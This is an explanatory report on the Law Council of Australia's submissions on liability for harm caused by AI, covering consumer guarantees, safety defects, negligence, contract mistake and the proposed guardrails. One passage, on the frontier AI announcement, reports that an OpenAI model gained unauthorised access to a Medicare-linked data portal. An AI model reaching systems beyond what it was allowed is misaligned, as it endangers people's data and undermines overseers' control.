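# The Law Council of Australia on legal liability for harm caused by AI

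## The Law Council and the Australian law on harm caused by products and services

The Law Council of Australia is the national body of the Australian legal profession. It comments on bills, inquiries and government proposals across federal law, and since 2020 it has told government several times who should be legally responsible when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. It has fairly consistently said that every party that builds, supplies or uses an AI system should be accountable, that existing law already covers many of the harms, and that new liability rules are worth having only where someone has shown a gap. To judge this position, readers need to know something about how a body with 17 member organisations forms a view, and about what existing law lets people do when they are injured or lose money.

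The Law Council dates from 1933, and its 17 members are organisations, not individual lawyers. Sixteen are the law societies, for solicitors, and bar associations, for barristers, of the six states and two mainland territories, though the names vary (Victoria's solicitors belong to the Law Institute of Victoria). The other is Law Firms Australia, which represents large firms. The Law Council of Australia's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), a submission to the Treasury, gave the number of lawyers represented through these bodies as more than 104,000. The Law Council now gives a figure of more than 110,000. A board of 23 directors meets quarterly to set policy. It consists of one director from each member body and six elected executive members, who oversee policy between meetings.

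### The submissions

A submission is a written answer to a public body that has asked for comment. Nine of the Law Council's bear on liability for harm caused by AI:

- 21 April 2020, to the Australian Human Rights Commission. *Human rights and technology* (2020) responded to the second phase of the Commission's consultation, on a set of proposals that included one about who is liable for an automated decision.
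- June 2022, to the Digital Technology Taskforce in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, on how Australia should regulate automated decisions and AI.
- 17 August 2023, to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* dealt with what governance AI needed beyond the largely voluntary arrangements of the time.
- 20 May 2024, to a Senate select committee. *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024) covered much of the same ground, so the Law Council attached its August 2023 text as an appendix.
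- 9 October 2024, to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024) concerned ten duties that the government had proposed a month earlier for those who build and use high-risk AI, and the form of legislation that should carry them.
- 20 November 2024, to the Treasury. The question in the Law Council of Australia's consumer law submission was whether the national consumer statute can cope with AI products and services.
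- 24 January 2025, to the Attorney-General's Department. *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* (2025) took up a recommendation of the royal commission into Robodebt, a federal scheme that had used automated calculations to raise unlawful welfare debts. The department wanted views on a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.
- 29 September 2025, to the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) responded to draft recommendations that AI-specific regulation be a last resort and that government pause work on the mandatory guardrails.
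- 3 July 2026, to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) discussed guidance on a new privacy duty, in force from 10 December 2026, to disclose certain automated decisions in privacy policies.

The list leaves out AI submissions on other matters, such as *Guidance Note* (2026), which covers the use of generative AI in cases before the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal.

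### How the Law Council forms a position

The Law Council of Australia's *Policy Portal* gives member bodies, section executives and committee chairs a shared list of inquiries and consultations. Sections group lawyers by field of practice, and their committees hold most of the specialist knowledge. The Business Law Section has 14 committees and working groups, according to the Law Council's *Our Committees*. Those with views on a topic contribute to the submission, which names them. Occasionally a committee gives its own views separately, as the Business Law Section's Intellectual Property Committee did in *Copyright and artificial intelligence* (2025).

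The Law Council thanked only three or four of its 17 member bodies for contributing to each of its submissions of May 2024, October 2024, November 2024, January 2025 and July 2026. The Law Society of New South Wales contributed to all five. The listed contributors include no body from Western Australia, Tasmania or the Northern Territory, and the only bar association among them is Victoria's. This is probably just how busy professional bodies divide up work. But although the Law Council represents "more than 104,000 lawyers", nobody polled them about AI.

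The contributors do not always agree. The November 2024 submission drew on both the Business Law Section's committee for competition and consumer law and the Legal Practice Section's committee for consumer law. The Law Council of Australia reported that some members thought the present statute could manage the risks of AI and others thought it could not, and it did not choose between these views. The Law Institute of Victoria wanted a single regulator for AI in consumer and financial services. The Law Council included this proposal but said it had no settled view of its own.

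Lack of time is part of the reason. The Treasury published its discussion paper in October 2024, and the submission is dated 20 November. The Law Council wrote that it could not consult its members enough in that time to settle on a way to close possible gaps in the statute. It still set out several measures, but warned that it "does not purport to express a preference" among them. Anyone who quotes a submission therefore has to check whose opinion each sentence reports. "We consider" and "we submit" introduce the Law Council's own opinion, while "we have received feedback" and "some of our members" introduce somebody else's, which is easy to misattribute to the whole profession.

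### Five routes to compensation

A person who seeks compensation in Australia brings a civil claim and usually carries the burden of proof, which means showing that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Some claims also require proof of fault, usually carelessness. Judges developed the law of contract and negligence, and statutes have since altered both. The rules on misleading conduct, consumer guarantees and safety defects are in the Australian Consumer Law (ACL), the national consumer protection statute, which forms Schedule 2 to the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010*. One accident can support several of these claims.

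**Contract.** Normally, only the parties to a contract can sue on it, and they can sue only each other. The claimant must prove that there was a contract, that the other party broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. The claimant usually doesn't have to prove carelessness, so a supplier that promised a working machine and delivered a broken one is in breach however careful it was. If the contract promises only reasonable care, however, the claimant must prove that the supplier was careless. Contracts often cap or exclude liability. Section 23 of the ACL makes an unfair term in a standard-form contract with a consumer or small business void, but two large companies are mostly free to divide the risk between them as they like.

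In **negligence**, anyone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care can sue, even without a contract. The claimant must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts ask what precautions a reasonable person would have taken, given how likely and how serious the harm was, how burdensome the precautions were and how useful the activity was. They readily find a duty not to injure people physically, but are much more reluctant to find one where the only loss is money.

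An Australian case from the 1930s, *Grant v Australian Knitting Mills*, illustrates both routes. Richard Grant, a doctor in Adelaide, developed severe dermatitis from woollen underwear that still contained chemicals from its manufacture. The shop was liable to Grant under the contract of sale even though it had not been careless. Grant had no contract with the manufacturer, so he had to prove negligence. The Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal, was willing to infer negligence because the chemicals should not have been there and, in the circumstances, carelessness in the factory was the likely explanation. This kind of inference depends on the court having a fair idea of what a properly run process looks like, so it is easy to draw for wool manufacturing.

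Under section 18 of the ACL, a business must not engage in misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. Anyone who loses money because of such conduct, customer or not, can sue the business and anyone knowingly involved. The business itself is liable even without fault, so a dealer who honestly but wrongly says that a car has had one owner is liable to a buyer who paid extra for that reason. The claimant must prove that the conduct was misleading and that it caused the loss, but the law treats a statement about the future as misleading unless the business produces evidence of reasonable grounds for it. With few exceptions, claimants cannot use section 18 to recover damages for death or personal injury. Another statute has parallel rules for financial products.

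The consumer guarantees in sections 51 to 63 of the ACL apply to goods and services that a consumer acquires, whatever the contract says. Goods must be of acceptable quality, fit for purpose and true to their description, and services must be provided with due care and skill. "Consumer" includes a buyer of goods worth up to $100,000, or of goods at any price if they are of a kind people ordinarily buy for personal or household use, so a small business often qualifies. Purchases for resale are excluded. The consumer can claim from the supplier and, for some of the guarantees on goods, from the manufacturer too. For goods, the consumer has to prove that they did not meet a guarantee, but not that anyone was careless. For services, the guarantee of due care and skill imposes a test close to the one for negligence.

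The remedies available under the ACL depend on whether something is classed as goods or services. The ACL definition of goods includes computer software, and in 2016 the Federal Court applied the consumer guarantees to games that the American company Valve sold as downloads. An AI tool that runs on someone else's servers and is used through a web browser is harder to classify.

Part 3-5 of the ACL makes a manufacturer liable when a safety defect in its goods injures someone. Under section 9, goods have a safety defect if they are less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, so goods can carry some risk without being defective. Courts consider the marketing, the instructions and warnings, and the uses that could reasonably be expected. The injured person does not need to have bought the goods or to prove negligence. Under section 7, "manufacturer" includes companies that put their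 own brand on someone else's product, and importers if the maker has no place of business in Australia.

In the 1990s, under the provisions that preceded the ACL, the Federal Court treated a company called Glendale as the manufacturer of caustic soda that it had bought in bulk and repackaged under its own name. A customer had suffered burns after using the caustic soda with hot water to clear a drain. The court found the product defective because the label carried no warning about hot water.

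In a claim over defective goods, the claimant and the manufacturer each bear part of the burden of proof, which becomes important for AI. The claimant must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The manufacturer can then avoid liability by proving a defence, for instance that the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods, or that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed it.

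### Where AI fits badly

In AI policy, a developer is a person or company that builds an AI model or system, and a deployer is one that uses an AI system to provide a product or service or to make decisions. A bank that builds and uses its own model for scoring loans is both. The AI supply chain is everyone between the first developer and the person who uses the system or feels its effects. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources framed its proposed guardrails as duties on developers and deployers, whereas the ACL's terms are "manufacturer" and "supplier". The Law Council of Australia thinks "manufacturer" is probably broad enough to cover developers of AI applications, and has suggested that Parliament could add the newer terms to the ACL if the old ones prove uncertain.

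AI makes the five routes harder to use because under each of them the claimant must connect a loss to something a particular defendant did, promised or supplied. An AI product may involve a model developer, a company that adapted the model, a hardware maker and a retailer, linked by layers of licences, and the claimant may not know which of them introduced the fault. Even the supplier may be unable to understand the system's reasoning. This causes the most difficulty in negligence, where the claimant has to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and the least under the consumer guarantees, where a buyer of goods can claim against the supplier by showing that they do not work, without explaining why. It can also make it harder for a manufacturer to find evidence for a defence. A system may also produce an output that no person chose or foresaw, which makes it harder to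 say whose conduct caused the harm. In addition, software changes after sale, while the safety-defect rules apply to the condition of the goods on the day the manufacturer supplied them. Many of these problems also arise with ordinary software, as the Law Council of Australia pointed out to the Treasury, and courts have been able to deal with online games that change through updates.

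## Responsibility along the AI supply chain, and the insurance contract made in error

The Law Council of Australia made its fullest argument about who should answer for AI in its submission of 17 August 2023. It wrote that everyone in the chain, from "the original developer to the final supplier", should have to answer for how AI is used. It called this product stewardship, a term Australians mostly know from recycling schemes, in which the companies that make and sell a product keep some responsibility for it after the sale. It also supported legislation that would make entities across the chain legally responsible and give them incentives to assess and reduce the risk of harm. The Law Society of New South Wales had sent the Law Council almost the same words about incentives a month earlier.

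This depends on companies sharing information. An insurer that buys software to rate drivers can hardly answer for the ratings unless the developer explains what data the software uses and how well it performed in tests. The Law Council therefore wanted disclosure at each stage of the chain, and wanted regulators to be able to check that companies were managing their risks. It named three main groups with ethical responsibilities: those who make AI software, those who gather the data, and the organisations that use the result. The data gatherers are easy to overlook in later discussions of "developers" and "deployers", although flawed data leads to flawed outputs.

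If a developer, a data company and an insurer all contributed to a loss, holding them accountable does not settle how much each must pay. On that question, the Law Council said only that the allocation of risk should take account of the parties' relative bargaining power. Under existing law, the answer depends on the kind of harm. Someone with a physical injury can generally recover the whole amount from any one of the wrongdoers. For financial loss or property damage caused by carelessness, legislation mostly limits each wrongdoer's liability to its own share, so the claimant has to find and sue all of them to recover the full amount, and recovers less if one is bankrupt. Spreading responsibility along the chain could therefore leave a person who has lost money with more defendants and a harder case.

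One of the Law Council's ideas would at least make defendants easier to find. The Law Council suggested that a "publisher of AI" might have to name a person as a contact point, by analogy with the "public officer" whom Australian companies appoint to deal with the tax office. A public officer is answerable for the company's tax obligations. The Law Council didn't define "publisher" or say whether the AI contact would be personally liable, though the term "contact point" suggests not. The idea still has some practical value because, as the Law Council pointed out, Australia mostly uses AI services developed by others, often overseas.

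### When it is enough to sue afterwards

A government that worries about a technology can restrict it in advance, or it can allow it and make companies pay for the harm. For most uses of AI, the Law Council of Australia preferred to make companies pay. It thought that sensible prohibitions were difficult to write for something that changes so fast and has so many uses, and that incentives to "detect and respond" could deal with many of the risks. It set four conditions, though. A restriction or prohibition may be unnecessary if:

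- someone is likely to detect significant harm to people or the environment promptly;
- money is an appropriate remedy for the people affected;
- penalties are appropriately substantial;
- claimants or regulators are likely enough to recover damages or penalties that companies have a reason to reduce the risk.

The Law Council added that transparency rules could help people detect harm and trace it to a particular company's AI. Companies might also have to disclose that they had carried out a risk assessment, though not necessarily its contents. That seems generous to the companies, since an injured person learns very little from knowing only that an assessment exists.

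An example with invented numbers shows why the chance of recovery matters. Suppose an AI product will cause $10 million of harm unless its developer spends $5 million to prevent it. The precautions are clearly worth taking. But some of the people harmed will never learn what happened, and others won't be able to identify or reach the developer, so suppose the developer has only a 30% chance of having to pay. Its expected liability is 0.3 × $10 million, or $3 million, so a developer that thinks only about money will not spend $5 million to avoid it.

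Penalties can change this calculation. If the developer also pays a penalty whenever it pays damages, and the chance of that is 30%, the two together must exceed about $16.7 million before the precautions save it money, because 0.3 × $16.7 million is the $5 million the precautions cost. They must reach about $33.3 million before the developer's expected payment equals the harm. So an "appropriately substantial" penalty may have to be more than twice the harm, on top of the damages. A penalty that large deters only a company that can pay it. A start-up with $8 million in assets risks at most $2.4 million in expectation, whatever the statute provides. Concern for their reputations also gives real companies a reason to take precautions, but only if the public finds out about the harm.

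Many AI harms meet the four conditions. If a warehouse robot crushes a customer's stock, the customer soon notices, the stock has a price, and the warehouse operator is easy to find. Bias in hiring software is much harder to detect, because a rejected applicant usually gets a standard email and has no reason to suspect bias. The Law Council of Australia cited an Amazon hiring algorithm that favoured words more common in men's résumés. Money is also a poor remedy for death or lost liberty. The Law Council also cited Robert Williams, an African American man from Detroit who spent hours in custody after facial recognition software wrongly identified him.

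Laws against fraud and deception operate after the event, and they work only if someone can detect the deception and find the culprit. The Law Council thought it far from clear that either would happen with AI-generated fakes, and noted that political fakes may not cause economic harm to any specific person. It therefore asked for a basic duty to disclose that content is AI-generated and, in some contexts, who made and distributed it. Liability after the event would also be inadequate for a large enough disaster, because no developer could pay for the harm.

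The Law Council also did not want to rely on liability for everything. It thought a moratorium on facial recognition and other biometric technology in high-risk decisions would be prudent until a legal framework was in place, and it suggested considering something like the European Union's ban on social scoring, in which authorities rate people on their behaviour. The conditions are probably best read as a test to apply to each use of AI separately. But applying the test requires evidence about how often people detect each kind of harm and recover their losses, and there is very little of that evidence for most uses of AI.

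### A bad driver with a valid policy

The Law Council of Australia's August 2023 submission gives one worked example of an AI error, taken from a 2022 article by the legal scholar Mark Giancaspro. A customer chooses a car insurance policy on an insurer's website and fills in a form. The insurer's software then issues a smart contract, which is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically, in this case on a blockchain. The software also builds a risk profile of the customer, sets the premium and decides whether to offer cover. It searches the internet and finds that the customer has an impressive social or professional record, so it classes the customer as a "reliable driver", although a human agent would have looked at the driving history and refused cover.

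Suppose the customer then crashes the car and claims. The insurer would like to say that the contract was a mistake. In ordinary speech it was, but contract law gives relief only for a few kinds of mistake:

- Both parties share a false belief about something fundamental, for example that the goods they are trading still exist.
- The parties are at cross-purposes, so that each is agreeing to something different.
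- One party is seriously mistaken about the contract and the other takes unfair advantage of it. In *Taylor v Johnson* (1983), a landowner signed an option to sell about ten acres for $15,000, believing that the price was $15,000 an acre. The High Court set the contract aside because the buyer believed she was making some such mistake and had tried to keep her from discovering it.

The insurance example doesn't fit any of these well. Insurer and customer agreed on the same policy at the same premium. An insurer that misjudges a risk has made a bad bargain, but taking risks that sometimes turn out badly is an insurer's business. The customer filled in the form without knowing how the software reached its decision, so could not have taken unfair advantage of the error. (If the customer had lied on the form, insurance law would give the insurer remedies for misrepresentation.) In the Law Council's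 example, the software "was coded to make decisions and did so", and whether any sensible underwriter would have made the same decision seems irrelevant.

The Law Council adopted text that calls this result absurd, since no reasonable insurer would have meant to cover such a driver. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the submission. The Law Council supports technology neutrality, which it explained as regulating the decision regardless of how it was made. A human underwriter who was overly impressed by a customer's career could not have cancelled the policy for mistake after a crash, so a neutral rule would also hold the insurer to its software's decision. Such a rule makes sense because the insurer chose the software, could have tested it and can spread the cost of its errors over many premiums, while the customer may have driven for months believing the car was insured. The Law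 Council took a similar position in November 2024, when it wrote to the Treasury that a business that uses AI for some of its functions remains responsible for the outcomes.

If the software had quoted an annual premium of $5 and the customer had guessed that something was wrong, the case would look more like *Taylor v Johnson*. A court would then have to decide whose mistaken belief counted, since nobody at the insurer had believed anything about this customer. The law on AI and mistake is uncertain, and this example shows it better than the reliable driver does.

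### The insurer's claim against the software company

If the insurer must honour the policy, it will probably try to recover the money from whoever sold it the software. It would like to argue that the software was unfit for rating drivers. Software counts as goods under the ACL, but the insurer is unlikely to qualify as a consumer, since underwriting software is not a household product and will probably cost more than $100,000.

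The sale of goods Acts of the states and territories add terms about quality and fitness for purpose to contracts for the sale of goods, but their definitions do not mention software. The Law Council of Australia cited two New South Wales cases. *Toby Constructions* (1983) supports treating software as goods if the seller supplies it on a physical device, while *Gammasonics* (2010) suggests that a pure download is not goods. A buyer who received a faulty program on a disc might therefore have rights that a buyer who downloaded the same program lacks. Companies now usually sell AI software through websites and downloads, so this distinction, which made some sense when most software came in a box, leaves most of the market outside the Acts.

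The gap may matter less for large companies, because commercial parties can generally agree to exclude the statutory terms, and software suppliers usually ask them to. An insurer with good lawyers will have negotiated its own promises about accuracy from the supplier. A mid-sized company that accepted the supplier's standard conditions is less protected, but it might have been unprotected even if software were goods.

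The Law Council saw "significant merit" in government clarifying the boundaries of liability in these situations and in others where AI does not perform as anticipated and someone suffers a loss. It did not say where the boundaries should lie. The fix for the sale of goods Acts is fairly obvious, since each state and territory could copy the ACL and add software to its definition of goods. The law of mistake is harder to fix, because the Law Council wanted liability rules to encourage companies to check their software, and a statute that let them escape contracts when the software behaved irrationally would give them less reason to do so.

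### The mandatory guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten guardrails in September 2024 to prevent harm from high-risk AI. Developers and deployers would have to manage risks, test their systems, allow for human control and give affected people a way to challenge outcomes. They would also have to share information along the supply chain and keep records that outsiders could inspect. The Law Society of New South Wales noted in *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), a letter to the Law Council, that nine of the ten duties were the same as in an existing voluntary standard. The guardrails would not compensate injured people, but the shared information and the records would give claimants some of the evidence they now lack.

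The department offered three ways to make the guardrails law. Option 1 was to write them into existing statutes one by one. Option 2 was framework legislation, with one Act setting out the guardrails and amendments bringing them into existing statutes. Option 3 was a new AI Act for the whole economy. The Law Council preferred Option 2, as it reminded the Treasury a few weeks later, and did not think a comprehensive AI Act was required "at this early stage". It had opposed such an Act in August 2023, arguing that Parliament would soon have to rewrite it because the technology would change, AI was being built into all sorts of products, and people's views about acceptable uses would shift.

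The Law Council preferred Option 2, which one of its contributors, the Law Society of New South Wales, saw as a middle course. But the Law Society warned that, because Option 2 relied on amending existing laws, it was "unlikely to capture AI developers". Existing statutes regulate banks, hospitals and employers, which are mostly deployers of AI. They may not cover a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. The Law Society thought Option 3 might fit better with overseas law, but expected it to overlap with existing laws and need frequent amendment.

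The department also asked whether it had divided the duties properly between developers and deployers. In its public summary of the submission, the Law Council of Australia supported guardrails that apply across the supply chain and throughout the life of an AI system. This is consistent with its 2023 statement that every party should be accountable, but such broad coverage is difficult to achieve with legislation that may not cover the first party in the chain. Adding "developer" and "deployer" to the ACL, as the Law Council has suggested, would help with consumer claims but would not change the guardrails.

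Others wanted developers to bear much more of the burden. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, told the Treasury that developers should bear the risks of harm from their systems, and that Australian businesses that deploy AI often lack the tools to manage those risks. Its *Mandatory Guardrails* argued that one set of duties for all developers and deployers would over-regulate some, under-regulate others, or both. Good Ancestors' argument is strongest for faults inside a model, which a deployer cannot see or repair. It is weaker for the reliable driver, because the developer of a general-purpose model could not know how an insurer would use it, and the insurer was well placed to notice that driving history played no part in the rating. Making developers liable for the model and deployers liable for their choice of use would probably suit both cases, though parties would argue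 about where to draw the line between the two. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2024) asked for legislation that makes clear who is legally accountable for complying with each guardrail and gives people accessible ways to seek redress.

### From guardrails to frontier developers

The government never enacted the guardrails. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall explained in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (2025) that the government used its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, to confirm that it would not implement them and to argue that existing law was sufficient. They called this a major reversal. The law firm MinterEllison reported in *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that the Plan also ruled out a standalone AI Act. The government had therefore agreed with the Law Council about the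 AI Act but rejected the framework legislation that the Law Council preferred to it. It is doubtful that the Plan met the Law Council's standard of evidence. In 2023 the Law Council had asked for a thorough analysis of gaps in existing law before any new industry-specific legislation, and that analysis would have been just as useful before deciding that no guardrails were needed.

Eleven months later the government changed course again, for a narrower group of companies. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation for frontier AI companies, which EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) described as developers of the most technologically advanced models. White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that these companies would have to carry out risk assessments.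 According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), they would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. A new regulator would have the power to penalise companies heavily. The government has not said when it will bring the bill to Parliament.

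The announcement followed the kind of failure that makes people worry about relying on liability after the event. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI reported the breach, and the government commissioned a review in September. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Two of these were to consider mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended, and to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Prompt reporting and substantial penalties are close to two of the Law Council's four conditions, and independent evaluation resembles its 2023 suggestion that AI software might be formally tested before release, as cars are.

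The new duties would reach the developers that Option 2 might have missed. But in 2023 the Law Council had warned against regulating only "large" or "major" providers, partly because a small provider can do serious harm to one person. The proposal selects companies by how advanced their models are, which is a slightly different test from size, but it would still leave most AI suppliers and nearly all deployers to existing law, including an insurer that rates drivers with an ordinary scoring model.

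## An AI product that injures someone after an update

Suppose a woman in Brisbane pays an electronics shop $4,000 for a household robot. An American company designs the robot and sells it under its own brand, using an AI model from another developer. The American company has no office in Australia, so an Australian importer brings the robots in. For fourteen months the robot carries laundry and empties the dishwasher without trouble. Then the American company sends a software update to make it work faster. The next day, the robot swings its arm while the owner is bending beside it and breaks her wrist.

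This hypothetical case raises most of the points the Law Council of Australia made to the Treasury about AI products in November 2024. The owner could sue over a safety defect, rely on the consumer guarantees or sue in negligence, and the update complicates each claim in a different way.

### Proving a safety defect

The safety-defect rules in Part 3-5 of the ACL cover goods but not services. A machine with built-in software is fairly easy to classify. In its final report on AI and the ACL (October 2025), the Treasury considered a security system that stores its footage online, and thought the whole package would most likely be goods. Classification is harder if the robot sends its camera images to the company's servers and a program there decides where the arm should go. Goods include their component parts, but Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence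 Systems*, found nothing in the ACL or the cases that settles whether an online service can be a component, and wants the law to make clear that it can. The Treasury suggested adding digital products to the ACL's definition of goods. It rejected a separate category for them, which the United Kingdom has, partly because people would then have to sort mixed products into three categories instead of two.

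Next, the owner must identify a manufacturer. Under section 7, the American company is a manufacturer because it assembled the robot and put its brand on it, and the importer is one because the American company has no place of business in Australia. The model's developer may also be one, as the producer of a component. If the owner did not know who made the robot, she could ask the shop, and section 147 would treat the shop as the manufacturer if it did not answer within 30 days. The definition of manufacturer starts with people who grow, extract, produce, process or assemble goods, which fits farms and factories better than software companies. The Treasury therefore suggested that the definition expressly mention makers of digital products.

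Then she has to show that the robot was less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, which is the test in section 9. Nguyen thinks this test is too vague for AI, because people may have no idea how safe a complicated system should be, or may expect too much after seeing the advertising. Courts often use technical standards to make the test more definite. For example, the New South Wales Court of Appeal treated a ladder's failure to meet the relevant Australian Standard as compelling evidence of a defect. The ACL has no mandatory standard for AI products. The Law Council of Australia thought consumers would benefit from one that required safe design and clear warnings, but the Treasury found no evidence to justify one yet.

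Nguyen would keep the present test for simple products and for AI covered by clear standards. For complicated designs, courts would use the American "risk-utility" test, which compares the product with a specific alternative. Suppose the company could have made the arm slow down near people. The programming would have cost $300,000, and slower robots would have been worth $100,000 less to their owners in total, but the change would have prevented ten injuries costing $80,000 each. The design is defective under this test because the change would have avoided $800,000 of harm at a total cost of $400,000.

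Critics object that this brings negligence into a law meant to work without proof of fault. Nguyen answers that judges already weigh risks against benefits when they decide what people are entitled to expect. The test also applies to the design, not the company's behaviour, so the company could not escape liability by proving that it had tested the robot carefully. But the owner would have to pay an expert to propose a better design, and she probably doesn't need that evidence, because most people would agree that a household robot should not break the wrist of someone standing next to it. Nguyen's proposal would matter more for something like diagnostic software, which will miss some illnesses however good it is.

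Finally, the owner must prove that the defect caused her injury. The Treasury's October 2024 discussion paper gives the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that runs into furniture, causing an item to fall and break. The Treasury suggested that the consumer might try to show that the manufacturer knowingly trained the system on unrepresentative data. That would be very difficult without the company's records, and the ACL does not require it, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it did not know about. The robot's owner has better evidence, because her robot was safe for fourteen months and hurt her a day after the update. If other owners had similar accidents that week, or if the robots behave properly once the company withdraws the update, she has a good case without anyone having to explain how the model works.

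### The defence that the robot was safe when sold

Unfortunately for the owner, the same evidence helps the manufacturers. Section 142 gives them a defence if they prove that the safety defect did not exist when the actual manufacturer supplied the goods, and her evidence that the update was to blame helps to show that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

The Law Council of Australia was concerned that this defence may not be appropriate for AI. The defence is based on the assumption that manufacturers have little or no control over goods after supplying them, but a company that sends updates can change a product years later. The Law Council partly answered this concern by saying that the ACL can already deal with updates to online games, citing the Federal Court's decisions against Valve in 2016 and Sony in 2020.

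Those decisions don't support the point very well. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, brought both cases because the companies had misled people about their rights to refunds for games. Neither case involved an injury or the defence in section 142. They help the robot's owner on whether software counts as goods, but they don't answer the question about updates.

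She could answer the defence with either of two arguments. The first is that the robot was defective from the start, because its design let a software change push the arm beyond a safe speed and no mechanical limit prevented this. The second is that the update was itself goods, which the American company supplied, already defective, on the day it sent the update out. A court might not accept that a free update is a "supply", since the ACL's definition refers to sale, exchange, lease and hire. Either argument could succeed, but an injured person would take a considerable risk by relying on them.

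The Treasury agreed that there was a problem. It thought the defence was meant to protect manufacturers from defects that arise after they have lost control of the goods. A manufacturer loses control of a kettle when it supplies it, but may lose control of a smart fridge that keeps receiving updates much later or not at all. The Treasury found the defences "broadly appropriate" but said that technical amendments might be necessary, and suggested borrowing the idea of control from other parts of the ACL. Such an amendment would need careful drafting, because the owner's most convenient defendant is the Australian importer, which never controlled the software. If the amendment referred to each defendant's own control, the importer could escape liability.

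The ACL's safety-defect provisions largely follow a 1985 EU directive. The EU has since replaced it with a directive that covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The new directive removes the time-of-supply defence if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. It also treats some connected digital services as components, and makes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control liable as a manufacturer. Nguyen recommends that Australia adopt versions of all these changes, but is less impressed by the directive's test for defects, which still depends on what people are entitled to expect.

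The manufacturers might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time of supply. Some people who wrote to the Treasury feared that companies would use this defence whenever an AI system did something unpredictable. The defence seems unlikely to succeed often. The Federal Court has called it very narrow, because a manufacturer must prove that nobody could have found the defect, not just that it was unaware of the defect itself. The Treasury saw no need to change the defence.

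If the update had also deleted the owner's family photographs, she could not recover compensation for them under Part 3-5, because Australian law does not treat personal data as property. The new EU directive covers destroyed or corrupted data, except data used for professional purposes. Nguyen wants Australia to do the same and to state expressly that recognised psychiatric illnesses count as injuries.

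### The shop and the companies behind it

The owner may prefer to go back to the shop. The Law Council of Australia noted that consumers may think they have to deal with merchants, hardware makers, software designers and internet providers, when under the consumer guarantees they need to deal only with the supplier. The shop guaranteed that the robot was of acceptable quality. The owner has to show that it was not, but she doesn't have to find the fault in the software. The Treasury's final report made the same point using its vacuum cleaner example. A consumer can also claim for reasonably foreseeable losses, which could include those from a broken wrist.

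But under the guarantee, courts generally ask whether goods were of acceptable quality when the consumer received them, though they can consider what people learned later. So the owner would again have to argue that the robot had a hidden weakness from the start. The Treasury's suggested amendment would not help, because it concerns only the defences to safety-defect claims.

If the shop pays, it can recover the money from a manufacturer that is responsible for the failure. Manufacturers of household goods cannot contract out of this duty. The arrangement is sensible because it leaves investigating the supply chain to businesses that have contracts with one another, not to the consumer. It works less well for a small shop that can recover the money only by suing in California. In the robot case, the shop can at least claim from the importer.

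In a safety-defect claim, the owner sues the manufacturers directly and can recover the full amount from any of them, because section 144 of the ACL makes manufacturers jointly liable when they are liable for the same loss from a safety defect. The manufacturers then have to argue among themselves about who pays what. Most of the Law Council's section numbers are right, but it wrongly cited section 144 for the rule that manufacturers cannot exclude their liability under the guarantees. That rule is in section 64, and section 150 bans excluding liability for safety defects.

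The Treasury had asked whether these rules suit AI, and the Law Council replied that they "may not be appropriate". Its explanation is thin. It wrote that an AI system "may be deemed solely responsible" for learning consumers' preferences and acting on them without its makers' knowledge, and that in other cases the makers may be partly or fully responsible. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money. Under the ACL, some business has to be responsible or the consumer gets nothing, and the Law Council had written earlier in the submission that a business remains responsible for the AI it uses.

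A better argument for the same conclusion is that the American company wrote the update and could have tested it, while the importer and the shop had no say in it and may not have known about it. Yet the importer and the shop are the easiest to sue, and if the American company doesn't reimburse them, they bear the cost of a mistake they could not have prevented. The Treasury was not persuaded that AI needs special rules. It pointed out that caravans also contain parts from many companies, and that the ACL's broad definitions have worked for them.

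### The same injury in negligence

A negligence claim avoids the problem of timing because a court would look at what the American company did when it prepared and released the update. It would not matter that the robot had been safe fourteen months earlier. The company could hardly deny that it owed its customers a duty not to injure them, so the dispute would be about whether it took reasonable care.

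Suppose the company tested the faster arm only in an empty laboratory and then sent the update to all 40,000 owners on the same night. It could have tested the robot near people, or sent the update to a few hundred homes first and watched for accidents. Both precautions are a small burden compared with the injuries they might prevent, so the injured owner would have a strong case. She would also have a strong case if the company had received several complaints and left the update in place for weeks. To prove any of this, she would need the company's test records and emails, which a court can order it to produce once she has sued. The importer and the shop would probably not be liable, since neither had anything to do with the update. The model's developer would be liable only if it had been careless too.

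But if the company tested the update near people and released it in stages, and the robot still did something that no reasonable test would have caught, the owner loses in negligence because the company was careful. She may also lose under Part 3-5 because the defect did not exist at supply. Unless a court accepts one of her two arguments against that defence, she probably has no claim against anyone. This is the clearest gap in the law on AI products, because the safety-defect rules are supposed to protect people who cannot prove carelessness but do not cover defects that arise after supply.

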